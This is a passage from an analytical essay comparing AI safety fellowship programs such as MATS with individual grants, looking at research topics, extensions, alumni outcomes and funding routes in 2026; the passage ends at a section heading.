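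All of this depends on how MATS labels its topics, and the labels have changed again. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, with 56 streams, some of them in more than one track.

| Winter 2027 track | Streams listed |
|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 |
| Policy and governance | 11 |
| Biosecurity | 9 |
| Theory | 6 |
| Founding and field-building | 6 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 |
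| Systems security | 4 |

These listings give an effective number of 3.7. This looks like a decline, even though MATS has added biosecurity and founding, because interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control are now all in the empirical track. If MATS divided that track into three equal parts, the same streams would give 7.9. The measure is useful for comparing cohorts only if the labels stay the same.

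The new tracks also add more variety in subject matter than in method. MATS lists seven of the nine biosecurity streams and four of the six theory streams in its empirical track as well. The other two theory streams, those of the Alignment Research Center and Richard Ngo, appear only under theory.

Broad track labels can also hide crowding. The summer 2025 posters included six on chain of thought, with three in oversight and control, two in evaluations and one in interpretability. All six would lose much of their value if future models stopped writing out their reasoning in readable form.

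Applicants' choices don't fully explain why so much of the research is empirical. MATS reports that 76% of applicants for summer 2026, who could select several tracks, selected the empirical track, compared with 85% of those who received offers. The share selecting policy and strategy fell from 20% of applicants to 13% of those with offers, and the share selecting computing infrastructure fell from 13% to 5%. The figures don't show how much of these differences came from the scoring and how much from the number of places in each track.

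### Looking across programs

The topics at MATS show only one program's choices. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) covers MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the programs' public lists and labeled each with research themes. Garg sees each project as a bet on a line of research, so the combined list should show where the field is betting as it trains new researchers.

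This is a good way to look for gaps, because a topic missing from MATS might be common elsewhere. But the result depends a lot on what counts as one bet. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, while MATS lists 56 streams for winter 2027, and a stream can have several fellows. Counting each project and stream equally would make the combined list 71% SPAR, even though SPAR's places are part-time and pay no stipend. Weighting each item by months of full-time work would better show where researchers spend their time.

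Projects with several labels cause another problem. One SPAR project, which looks for signs of deception inside a model, has the labels "Alignment", "AI control" and "Mechanistic interpretability". If it counted once under each label, the shares would add up to more than 100% and the effective number would no longer make sense. Counting it as a third of a project under each label would fix that.

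The programs also share some mentors. Yiyou Sun, who helps lead that SPAR project, mentored a MATS scholar in summer 2025. If the four programs shared many mentors, they would offer less variety than one would expect from four separate lists. The lists also cover only the projects mentors offered, not what fellows ended up doing or what they would have done with individual grants.

### Would individual grants have been more varied?

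The Long-Term Future Fund is the obvious comparison because it gave many small grants to individuals. Its grants do not seem to have been sorted into research topics that match MATS's tracks, so nobody can say whether they were more varied than a MATS cohort. The records needed to find out exist. Someone could combine the fund's research grants from the year to March 2023 with the MATS projects from the same period, label each by topic without knowing which list it came from, and compare the effective number of topics in each list.

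The study would have to exclude grants to MATS alumni, because counting them as individual grants would make the two lists look more alike than they would have been without the program. The fund paid for 30 extension projects by scholars from the winter 2023-24 cohort alone, who were continuing work they had begun at MATS. If the 30 were typical of their cohort, about 13 were on interpretability.

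For now, only a rough comparison with the whole field is available. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, and that most teams in fellowship programs do too. In summer 2026, 85% of the people with MATS offers had selected the empirical track, though some had also selected others. On this evidence, MATS is about as empirical as the field. The program may simply reflect the field, or years of fellowship programs may have helped make the field this way.

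Programs may influence the field most through what fellows do next. MATS has acknowledged a real concern that training programs could fill the field with people who have "naive or overly deferent viewpoints". Nanda said scholars often want to stay in the area they worked on at MATS. If most of them stay, the mix of topics in today's cohorts will affect research for years after the stipends end.

MATS has tried to counter this by teaching scholars about the rest of the field. In winter 2023-24 it held weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is and which research to prioritize. Scholars rated their understanding of the main organizations' agendas 1.93 points higher at the end of the program than at the start, on a ten-point scale, which was a bigger gain than in their technical skills. But more than half wanted fewer discussions, the median scholar attended four of the seven,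 and MATS planned to make them opt-in. Scholars may also learn about other agendas without switching to one.

An individual grant gives a researcher more freedom to follow an unpopular idea, if a grantmaker will fund it. A program can offer the same freedom only if it has a mentor who likes the idea. Mentors can also start new lines of work, and one credited an early MATS cohort with a line of research on steering vectors, a way to change a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. Whether grants or programs leave more room for unfamiliar ideas therefore depends on whether grantmakers or mentors are more willing to support them, and the published figures don't show which.

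### Programs for people who don't do research

Some people object that the programs concentrate too much on research. AI safety also needs people who can found and run organizations, organize communities and explain the subject to the public. Critics argue that these careers are more neglected than research, yet almost every entry program is for researchers. Individual grants have sometimes paid for such work. The early Long-Term Future Fund grants that Sempere looked up included one for videos and one for a community center.

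The complaint that bundling narrows the range of research is less true than it used to be. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes a grid of programs for people at different stages, with separate columns for technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work such as operations and communications. Besides research fellowships, the grid lists several incubators for new organizations, Tarbell for journalism, Frame for communications and Pathfinder for university organizing. The post's author filled it in with help from Anthropic's Claude and calls it "somewhat vibes based", so it is more useful as a list of examples than as a count of places.

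MATS has responded with a founding and field-building track for winter 2027. MATS argues that the field's bottleneck is "increasingly organizational", and invites founders, field-builders, and generalists to apply. The mentors include Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, and Rosie Campbell of Eleos. Oliver Habryka, who had told Kidd that MATS selected too much for machine-learning skill, is also a mentor, so he can choose fellows by his own standards.

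The track is still small, with 6 of the 56 streams, and three of those six also appear in other tracks. But it does change whom the program is looking for. In winter 2023-24, mentors thought that 43 of 56 scholars could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but that only 9 could found a research organization. Founding an organization is harder than writing a paper, which explains some of the gap, but the program had also recruited people mainly for their research ability.

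A fellowship covers only a founder's initial costs. In the discussion of that cohort, a commenter suggested that $300,000 would support a new team of three for about nine months, including computing. Someone replying for MATS thought that was on the low side and said that many alumni had struggled to raise money for new organizations. Three fellows on the winter 2027 stipend would receive a total of $57,600 over twelve weeks. That gives them time to test an idea with an experienced founder, but if the idea is good, they will soon need a much larger grant of their own.

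## What happens to fellows when the stipend ends?

Most MATS fellows stay on after the twelve weeks in an extension that the program also pays for. When they leave, fellows take a job, do a doctorate, found an organization, join another fellowship, work independently or leave AI safety. Those with a job or a university place no longer need a grant in their own name, but those who want to work independently usually do, and may ask a funder for the kind of individual grant that the fellowship replaced.

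### Extensions

MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, with a mentor, computing and a stipend of $7,680 a month. More than 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension receive one. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of work that fellows submit during the main program. *Applying to MATS* puts the share of all fellows who continue at about 75%. If both rates describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows apply. In May 2026 MATS advertised that over 80% of *fellows* receive an extension, but that figure probably refers to applicants.

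The MATS extension stipend is $46,080 for six months or $92,160 for twelve, compared with $19,200 for the main program. In a cohort of 120, 90 people would continue at the 75% rate. Their stipends would cost $4.1 million if they all stayed for six months and $8.3 million if they all stayed for twelve, compared with $2.3 million for the whole cohort during the main program. Most of the money MATS pays to fellows therefore goes to people who have already finished the advertised program. MATS also covers housing and computing during the extension.

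*Applying to MATS* estimates that extensions make up about 60% of the time fellows spend at MATS, which is the share if three-quarters of them stay for six months. If they all stayed for a year, the share would be 75%.

Pivotal, a nine-week research program in London, offers extensions of up to six months. In spring 2026 it reported that about 90% of applicants from its last cohort were accepted. A few months earlier, Pivotal's *AI Safety Research Fellow* put the rate for the cohort before that at 70%. Pivotal's cohorts have about 25 people, so the difference is at most five or so decisions. At either program, an extension is more like a normal part of the fellowship than a second competition.

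Extensions used to involve an outside funder. The MATS extension that ran from April to July 2024, after the winter 2023-24 cohort, accepted 36 of 50 applicants, according to MATS's review of it. Scholars needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that MATS alumni and contractors rated well, and funding they had secured themselves, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

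That arrangement took up funders' time, but it meant someone outside the program assessed each scholar after ten weeks of research. Now that MATS arranges the funding, a fellow can spend up to 15 months in the program before any funder has to assess them.

Almost all of the scholars who stayed for the extra months in 2024 said they had only started to build momentum by the end of the main program and were far from having publishable results. About three-quarters of them later published a paper, a blog post or code. Ending every fellowship at ten or twelve weeks would have saved money, but many projects would have stopped just as they were becoming useful.

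### Where one group went

The review of the 2024 extension also has the clearest breakdown of what scholars did next. About five months after the extension, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 scholars. MATS reported the results as percentages, which the table converts to numbers of people.

| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| Doctorate | 4 |
| Job at an established organization | 3 |
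| Unemployed | 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |
| Co-founded an organization (Decode Research) | 1 |

The third row is uncertain because the review's summary puts 6% of respondents at technical safety organizations, while its main text puts about 17% at established organizations. The table uses the higher figure because it brings the total to 18.

Independent research was the most common outcome, but few people had hoped for it. In a survey of 16 scholars near the end of the extension, almost all named joining an existing organization as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who aimed for a safety job at a frontier AI company and got one, though one person joined such a company in a technical role unrelated to safety. Plans for doctorates worked out better, and at least two people got their first-choice place.

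More than half of the 16 worried about their technical readiness, since some of the jobs they wanted required three to five years of engineering experience. Others had visa problems or were uneasy about living on grants. A few wondered whether doing MATS again was their "best, realistic option". MATS called the three cases of unemployment a partial failure of its process for helping people leave the program, and intended to provide more career coaching and backup plans.

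Eighteen people are too few to give reliable rates, and the job market has changed since 2024. Ryan Kidd said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about 98% of past fellows were employed in some capacity. He also said there would always be AI safety jobs for the best people. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling.

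Kidd also explained why people who have retrained still fail to get hired. Some managers at AI companies already supervise 10 to 20 people, so they look for recruits who can soon lead others. The organizations have money and vacancies, but they tell MATS that applicants fall short. The field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. Kidd warned that MATS alone often isn't enough to get a job, and that fellows also need a strong piece of research and a trusted reference.

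*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article based on 25 interviews, describes a similar mismatch, in which organizations receive hundreds of applications for a single position, 670 in one case, yet leave positions unfilled for months. The job seekers interviewed were experienced professionals from other fields, so their difficulties may differ from those of MATS fellows, whose median age is 27. But if employers would rather leave a position empty than hire someone who needs close supervision, recent fellows will have trouble too.

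### How many stay in the field

In early to mid-2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four cohorts answered its first large alumni survey, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. MATS's combined figure is 78%.

About 85 alumni didn't reply, and nobody knows how many of them worked on alignment. The true share for all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of them did, to about 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field are probably less interested in answering a survey about it, so the true share is more likely to be below the 78% found among respondents than above it.

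Later figures do not include a response rate. In late 2025 Kidd wrote that 80% of alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety. In August 2026 MATS reported that 75% of alumni from before 2026 worked in AI safety or security. The second group adds two cohorts totaling about 175 people. If the older alumni stayed at 80%, an overall figure of 75% would mean that about two-thirds of the newer ones work in the field. The newer alumni have had less time to find work, but some of the older ones may also have left the field.

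These percentages do not measure how many people have jobs. In the podcast interview, Kidd first described the 80% as having permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some were independent researchers with grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought that was a fine situation. For a funder trying to make fewer grants to individuals, though, a researcher who needs a new grant every year is quite different from one on an employer's payroll.

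Other programs publish less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of its more than 200 fellows and their employers but gives no rate for the whole group. Such a list can also go out of date. This one places former fellow Claire Dennis at GovAI, while her profile on the same page places her at Microsoft. Pivotal says that some of its 129 alumni have worked at places including the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, others have started doctorates at universities such as Oxford and Stanford, and a handful have founded organizations.

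Even less is known about the people who leave. About a quarter of MATS's alumni from before 2026 are outside the field, but MATS doesn't break down what they do. In the 2024 survey, one was doing postdoctoral research on other subjects and still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another felt that MATS had shown them they had no place in AI safety, though they wondered if this was "a realization for the better". It may be worth paying a few months' stipend for someone to find that out early.

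### Another fellowship

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is based on profiles he collected, mostly from LinkedIn, of 647 people from nine programs. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the program in question and 72 afterwards, so 13 must have done both. The table shows the programs with more than 50 people.

| Program | People | Fellowship before | Fellowship after |
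|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The true rates are probably higher. Clay's data include people who were still in a program and had not had a chance to do another. People with a well-known fellowship on their profile may also leave out a more junior one.

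Clay chose programs that should lead directly to a job, so he was surprised that more than 10% of their fellows did another fellowship, which didn't seem very efficient to him. A commenter replied that a fellowship provides money and mentorship for changing careers. The commenter argued that some people need about three months for that and others need six, so a second fellowship may just be the second half of the same process.

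The figures for MATS and ERA fit the commenter's view fairly well. MATS fellows were twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, while at ERA it was the other way round. Clay took this as a sign that ERA works partly as a feeder for other programs. He found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI and six between ERA and MATS, counting moves in either direction. Claire Dennis, for example, went from ERA to a research post at GovAI before joining Microsoft.

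The comparison also makes MATS look more efficient than it is. A fellow who does nine weeks at one program and three months at another counts as a repeat, but someone who spends three months at MATS and then a year in its extension does not, despite receiving far more support. MATS alumni may rarely need a second fellowship because most of them have already had the equivalent of one in the extension.

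A second fellowship has drawbacks that an extension avoids. The fellow has to apply again, which can take up to 22 hours for a program like MATS if yeedrag's experience is typical, and may have to change mentors and abandon a half-finished project. They also take a place that could have gone to a newcomer, though the second program chose them over the newcomers, presumably because they had learned something from the first. Moving also lets a fellow try a different kind of research, which an extension with the same mentor may not.

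Repeat fellowships would be more worrying if people were doing them because they couldn't find work. Clay's counts don't distinguish those people from fellows moving up from a junior program to a senior one. Asking repeat fellows what else they had applied for would help.

### Moves to AI companies

Some donors worry that fellowship programs train staff for AI companies whose products the donors consider dangerous. Retention figures don't settle this, because they usually count a safety job at an AI company as a success. In the 2024 survey, most MATS alumni on company safety teams chose the alignment and control category.

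One of the 72 respondents (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", the work of making models more powerful. Two more alumni gave that answer in September 2024, but MATS had already closed the dataset and left them out. Including them would raise the figure to three of 74 (4.1%), which MATS thought would be misleading because it had also excluded other alumni who replied late.

Clay's estimate is similar. When a commenter asked how many fellows had gone to frontier AI companies, he said 4.5%, or around 30 people, had jobs there outside the safety teams. His nine programs include some for policy and journalism, so the rate among technical researchers is probably higher. The 30 could include people in security or policy as well as those who train models. The commenter asked for a breakdown by company and role, which would be more informative than the total.

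Fellows have a strong financial reason to consider these companies. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer at one of them might earn about $350,000, while research scientists at FAR.AI were getting $100,000 to $170,000. MATS's extension stipend is worth $92,160 a year.

Even a complete list of fellows' later jobs would not show whether the programs increase the number of people who build more powerful models, because it would not show what the fellows would have done otherwise. Suppose five fellows out of 100 take such jobs after a program. A critic could object that charity helped to train those five, but if ten would have taken such jobs without the fellowship, the program has halved the number. If only two would have, the program has added three, and the critic would be right.

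### Would they have stayed anyway?

A retention rate of 75% or 80% counts everyone who works in AI safety after the program, including people who would have ended up there without it. The share who work in the field because of the program could be much smaller.

AI Safety Camp is a part-time program in which teams work on a project for a few weeks. Its organizers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). Of the 24 participants who answered a survey, 17 (71%) worked on AI safety or had side projects in it. But the survey reached only about a tenth of all participants, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps.

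Of those 101, 21 first published work on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. Arb Research excluded them, leaving eight people whom the camp had plausibly turned toward AI safety. It concluded that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have joined the field.

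The 71% and the 8% come from different samples, and the 8% depends on Arb's judgment about eight careers. The 8% also can't be applied to MATS, which is longer and full-time. MATS might change more careers because it gives people much more help, or fewer because it picks people who are already likely to succeed. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without any stipend, and people that determined may have found another way into the field.

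Retention can also understate what a program does, because it doesn't measure whether the program helped someone start a year earlier or do better work. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These are the alumni's own guesses, but getting good researchers started sooner is valuable to people who think there is little time left.

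A retention rate also gives a fellow who founds an organization the same weight as any other fellow who stays in the field. One respondent told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founders of Timaeus, another research organization, told MATS that something like their research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that the program brought it forward by more than a year. If either account is right, a cohort that produced one such organization could have done more good than another with a higher retention rate.

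### The postponed decision

A fellow who finishes without a job and wants to continue independently may need an individual grant. Bundling then only postpones the funder's decision about that person. The more often this happens, the less grantmaking time bundling saves.

In late 2025, MATS surveyed its fellows and asked about later funding. It heard from 123 people, a little over a quarter of its fellows up to then, and could match 106 of them to a cohort. The share who reported receiving funding after MATS fell from 90% for the fourth cohort to 22% for people whose latest stage was the eighth cohort's extension. The table combines people who did an extension with those from the same cohort who did not.

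| Cohort | Respondents | Reported later funding |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (summer 2023) | 10 | 90% |
| Fifth | 10 | 90% |
| Sixth | 23 | 65% |
| Seventh | 30 | 30% |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 33 | 21% |

Several things other than a steep decline in the need for grants could explain this pattern. The most recent alumni had barely finished when they answered, so few could have received a grant yet. The share with a publication was also lowest for the eighth cohort. MATS counted a blank answer as a "no", and alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to take part. When a table row covers only ten people, one different answer changes the rate by ten percentage points.

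The change in who pays for extensions may also have affected the answers. In the sixth cohort, 10 of the 12 respondents who had done an extension reported later funding, compared with 5 of the 11 who had not. In the seventh and eighth cohorts, the two groups reported it at about the same rate. This would make sense if earlier scholars counted the grants they had to find for their own extensions, and later fellows didn't count money that MATS had arranged. Part of the decline would then be due only to MATS taking over paying for extensions.

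The 2024 survey gives a better idea of how many fellows might return to a funder. If 29% of a 120-person cohort became independent researchers, as in that survey, there would be about 35 of them. Their applications would take the funder roughly 105 hours at three hours each, or 350 at ten hours each. Both figures are small compared with the 6,500 hours that bundling saved in the earlier worked example.

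Arb estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's records that funding an AI safety researcher cost about $80,000 a year. At that rate, funding 35 people would cost $2.8 million a year, more than the entire cohort's stipends during the main program. A funder that budgets only for the fellowship could find that supporting its successful graduates costs more than training them did.

Arb made a related argument that the value of training new researchers depends on who pays for their later work. If a government, university or company pays, the funder that trained them gets that work at no further cost. If the funder has to keep paying, it must choose between supporting new people and supporting established ones. Training more people makes sense if the funder has more money than good projects to fund, but much less sense if money is already short.

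### What the funder knows by then

When a former fellow applies, the funder has much more evidence about them than it would have had before the program. It can read a research plan and usually a poster or paper, talk to a mentor who has watched the applicant work for months, and find out whether the applicant got an extension and what they did with it.

MATS found that applications poorly predict how fellows will do, so a grantmaker who can see what someone did in three months of self-directed work is better able to judge them than one who has only a résumé.

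An extension alone is weak evidence that a fellow would make good use of a further grant, because so many fellows get one. Suppose 60% of fellows would use a further grant well, and the program gives extensions to 90% of them and 65% of the others. If every fellow applied, 80% would get an extension. Of those, 68% would use a grant well, only slightly more than the 60% among all fellows. Of those turned down, 30% would. A funder should therefore give more weight to a refusal than to an extension, and the most weight to the fellow's work.

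The funder also has to consider why this person is applying. If employers hire the strongest fellows quickly, those who ask for grants will be weaker on average than their cohort. But some apply because they can't get a visa for the country where the jobs are, and others because they want to pursue an idea that no organization is working on. Those with such an idea may be among the people a funder most wants to support. Asking applicants which jobs they applied for, and whether they would take one, would help the funder tell these cases apart.

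Waiting for better evidence can be expensive. A fellow who completes the main program and a twelve-month extension will have received $111,360 in stipends by the time a funder first considers them individually. The new MATS Residency, which supports researchers for 6 to 24 months, could delay that decision further. If a mentor can tell after three months that someone is unlikely to succeed, it is expensive to extend them for a year instead of saying so.

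The period after the stipend can be hard on former fellows too. One alumnus, after years of applying for safety jobs, told MATS in 2024 that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me". Another called independent research grueling and lonely. Fellows who wait until the last stipend payment to look for a grant may go months without income, so they have to apply while their research is still unfinished. MATS's research managers help with grant applications and deadlines, and the funder can help by deciding before the stipend runs out.

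## Which researchers still need a grant of their own?

People who have never been fellows also apply for individual grants. A place at MATS comes with fixed dates, an office in Berkeley or London, and a mentor who has agreed to supervise the work. Some good researchers can't use that package, and others need only a small part of it.

### People whom programs fit badly

A researcher with an unusual idea may not match any mentor. EA Funds' *December 2021* lists a Long-Term Future Fund grant of $50,000 to John Wentworth, who had his own research agenda, for six months of open-ended work. A grantmaker who approves such a grant is relying mostly on their judgment of the researcher.

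Manifund's *Where regrantors give* describes similar bets. The regrantor Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". He and two others gave $80,000 for research on acausal interactions, in which agents that can't affect each other directly still take each other's likely decisions into account. Larsen had asked several people he trusted about the team and heard only good things.

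Experienced researchers are another poor fit. They may not need a mentor, and they may not be able to live on $6,400 a month. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes a grant program for individuals at any career stage. Its examples of suitable applicants include a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety and a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study.

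Some people can't move or stop work for three months. Robi Rahman used a grant from the same program for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree at Harvard. He now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many programs would have been impossible to combine with his degree. BlueDot's *Programs*, for example, describes the Deep Field Fellowship as eight weeks of full-time, in-person work in San Francisco. BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food, but that doesn't help someone who has a job to keep or a parent to look after.

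Individual grants have geographical limits too. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including India and China, so a researcher in India may be better off with a program that can bring them to London. Coefficient Giving, however, accepts applicants from any country.

Finally, some people need a small amount of money quickly. Manifund's regrantors have paid $502 for a researcher to travel from China to a conference on AI control, $900 for a student to present interpretability work at a major machine-learning conference, and $600 for someone to take a poster to Tokyo. These people already had the research and needed only travel money. A fellowship would be far more than they needed, and it might come too late. Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that programs recruit once or twice a year, with short application windows, and that by October many of the coming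 winter's cohorts had closed.

Even fellows sometimes need extra money. In May 2026 Neel Nanda gave $19,000 through Manifund to a project titled "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", apparently from his own stream.

### What a grant offers, and what it lacks

A grant lets the researcher choose the topic, the dates and the location, and often change all three. Bryce Cai, a co-founder of a biology software startup, got a Coefficient Giving grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety. He planned to work through introductory projects, but when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered him an internship, he took that instead. He now works there full-time. A fellow who left in the middle of a cohort would let down a mentor and leave a spot unfilled.

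A grant can also pay for things no fellowship includes. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, used one to spend a year on AI governance, with six months at each of two research institutes. A second grant supported his doctorate at Cambridge while he helped run a program for AI governance researchers in Africa. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree and later joined the UK AI Security Institute.

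Coefficient Giving chose these people to advertise its grants, so they are not a fair sample. Cai thinks that without the money he would have made the move several months later, which suggests that some successful grantees would have entered the field anyway.

Grantees usually lack an institution. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* describes grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. The agreement rules out any employment relationship, and grantees must handle their own taxes. Anyone who finds a full-time job returns the unspent money. BlueDot asks for weekly updates and provides regular check-ins and introductions, but this is much less supervision than a mentor gives.

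Some funders also provide other things a fellowship program would, such as office space. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, lets applicants to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* ask for money, office space, computing, or any combination of them. The offices are in San Francisco and Berlin, and Foresight prefers people who will use them, so the program suits a researcher who lacks colleagues better than one who can't move.

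### Where individual grants stand in 2026

For years the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place to ask for a small AI safety grant, but it closed in August 2026. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants from the fund since 2017, totaling just under $35 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund had struggled to keep up with demand. In 2023 it reported giving out about $1 million a month and accepting 37.4% of the applications it didn't reject at first glance. But it was unsure of its future income, so it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard, leaving those applicants unfunded.

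According to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund closed partly because its managers wanted to do other work. Many of the grants that most excited them, such as grants to individuals, also took a lot of time and created legal risk for the charity that hosted the fund. Lack of money was not the main reason for closing.

**The Transformative AI Fund.** EA Funds replaced the old fund with this one, which has a full-time team and accepts applications at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The fund started with about $1 million, which would pay for about 23 grants at the old fund's lifetime average of about $43,000. The old fund made 263 grants in its busy year. EA Funds is trying to raise more money. It also thinks the field already does a lot to develop people and too little to start organizations, so it may prefer other applicants to a junior researcher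 who wants to study. It has not yet promised response times. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* postpones any evaluation until the fund has a track record, probably in early 2027.

Most of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a platform Oliver Habryka launched in 2026. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains that evaluators rank applications in the order they would fund them, and funders decide which evaluators to follow. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost. Habryka expected the first round to give out $15 million to $25 million, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the grants have been decided.

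This saves funders time, much as bundling does. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't know any of the evaluators should set aside about 10 hours to choose some, compared with 50 hours to read applications and pick projects directly. Evaluators spend 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours each quarter.

The savings come partly from not fully reviewing every application. A screening team reads them all, but evaluators can ignore anything outside their expertise. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so one recommendation of $500,000 pays the same as 25 recommendations of $20,000 and takes much less work. This gives evaluators a reason to neglect individuals.

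The other drawback is the wait. Someone who applied just after the August deadline would hear back in January. Funders can shorten the wait by giving trusted people a budget for immediate grants. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get at least part of their money within a week or two, but the first round had few such grants.

BlueDot's rapid grants program has gone furthest in reducing the work of judging small grants. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, from earlier in 2026, lists 77 grants, averaging about $650 and mostly for computing. By late November, BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* listed 1,362 grants totaling $4.3 million, more grants than the Long-Term Future Fund ever made. Grants are now capped at $20,000, the application form takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days.

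The early program looked for work already under way, a specific cost that was holding it up, and a reason to think the work mattered. It is much easier to judge whether someone needs $600 of computing than whether they will become a good researcher. A mistake also costs little, because the average grant is about $3,200. BlueDot skips most of the investigation, pays a lump sum, and asks for a short report within 60 days of the end of the work.

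BlueDot also saves time by favoring people whose background it recognizes. According to BlueDot's *Grants*, applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, but course participants and active members of the AI safety community are more likely to get a rapid grant. An outsider may therefore have the same trouble here as with references at MATS.

Manifund's regranting saves time by letting one person decide on each grant. A regrantor who already knows an applicant's work can skip much of the investigation and doesn't have to persuade a committee. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants and spent $2.0 million of their $2.1 million budget.

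About half of those grants were for $5,000 or less. But eight projects received more than half of the money, and most of the eight were organizations or teams. Forethought, a research group, got $365,000. Under regranting, an applicant's chances also depend on whether one of a few people notices them and likes the idea.

**grantmaking.ai**, a public database of AI safety projects, held a $1 million round in summer 2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Gavin Leech, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd of MATS reviewed the applications and made the decisions. Most of each application was public, so other people could comment on it and save the reviewers some research. But applicants have less privacy this way, and early comments or a well-known name could sway the reviewers.

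| Route | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, rapid | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Staff |
| BlueDot, career transition | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | Staff |
| Coefficient Giving, career development | No fixed range | Target of 6 weeks | Staff, sometimes with advisors |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | No promise yet | Full-time team |
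| Manifund | Half at $5,000 or less | Varies | One regrantor |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | About 2 weeks after the priority deadline (planned) | Three reviewers |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed range | 2 to 5 months | Funders, guided by evaluators |

A junior researcher in late 2026 has more places to apply than before the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Grants of a few thousand dollars are the easiest to get, while someone who wants a year's living costs has fewer choices. BlueDot has made only 84 career transition grants, averaging about $63,000, and Coefficient Giving expects applicants to show that they can't get enough money elsewhere.

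### Independent research inside a program

In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency for experienced researchers. It offers much of what an individual grant does and adds a salary. MATS will take up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months and pay them $155,000 to $285,000, depending on track, experience and location. Even the lowest salary is about 1.7 times the MATS extension stipend for a year. Residents also get health insurance, a pension, paid leave and computing with no preset limit.

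Applicants choose one of three tracks.

- **Bridge** is for people with research experience who are moving into AI safety or need time to build up a body of work in it. It suits professors, industry researchers and people who have just finished a doctorate, but not beginners.
- **Anchor** is a two-year staff position for people who want to develop their own agenda without doing a doctorate or a postdoc.
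- **Incubation** is for people starting a new research agenda or organization, alone or as a team.

Residents propose their own work and don't need a mentor to choose them. MATS staff review the applications, with input from advisors where appropriate. MATS lists some areas it especially wants to support, such as keeping automated alignment research checkable, but invites other ideas. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in the MATS offices in London, Berkeley or Washington, DC, so someone with family commitments elsewhere could do much of the work from home.

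This solves several problems that people used to take to a grantmaker. It does little for a junior researcher with an unusual idea and no record, and nothing for someone who needs $600. It is also expensive, since thirty residents would cost $4.7 million to $8.6 million a year in pay alone. The Transformative AI Fund's starting money would cover three to six residents for a year.

The Bridge track is also meant for MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", which may surprise donors. The application lists timing, visa and hiring constraints as possible reasons. The Residency could preserve a lot of useful work if these people would otherwise leave research while they wait. But if they would have found another safety job in the meantime, a charity would be paying at least $155,000 a year to keep someone available for a rich company. MATS asks applicants what they would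 do without a place, which should help it tell these cases apart. The first residents are due to start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

### Should funders keep a direct route?

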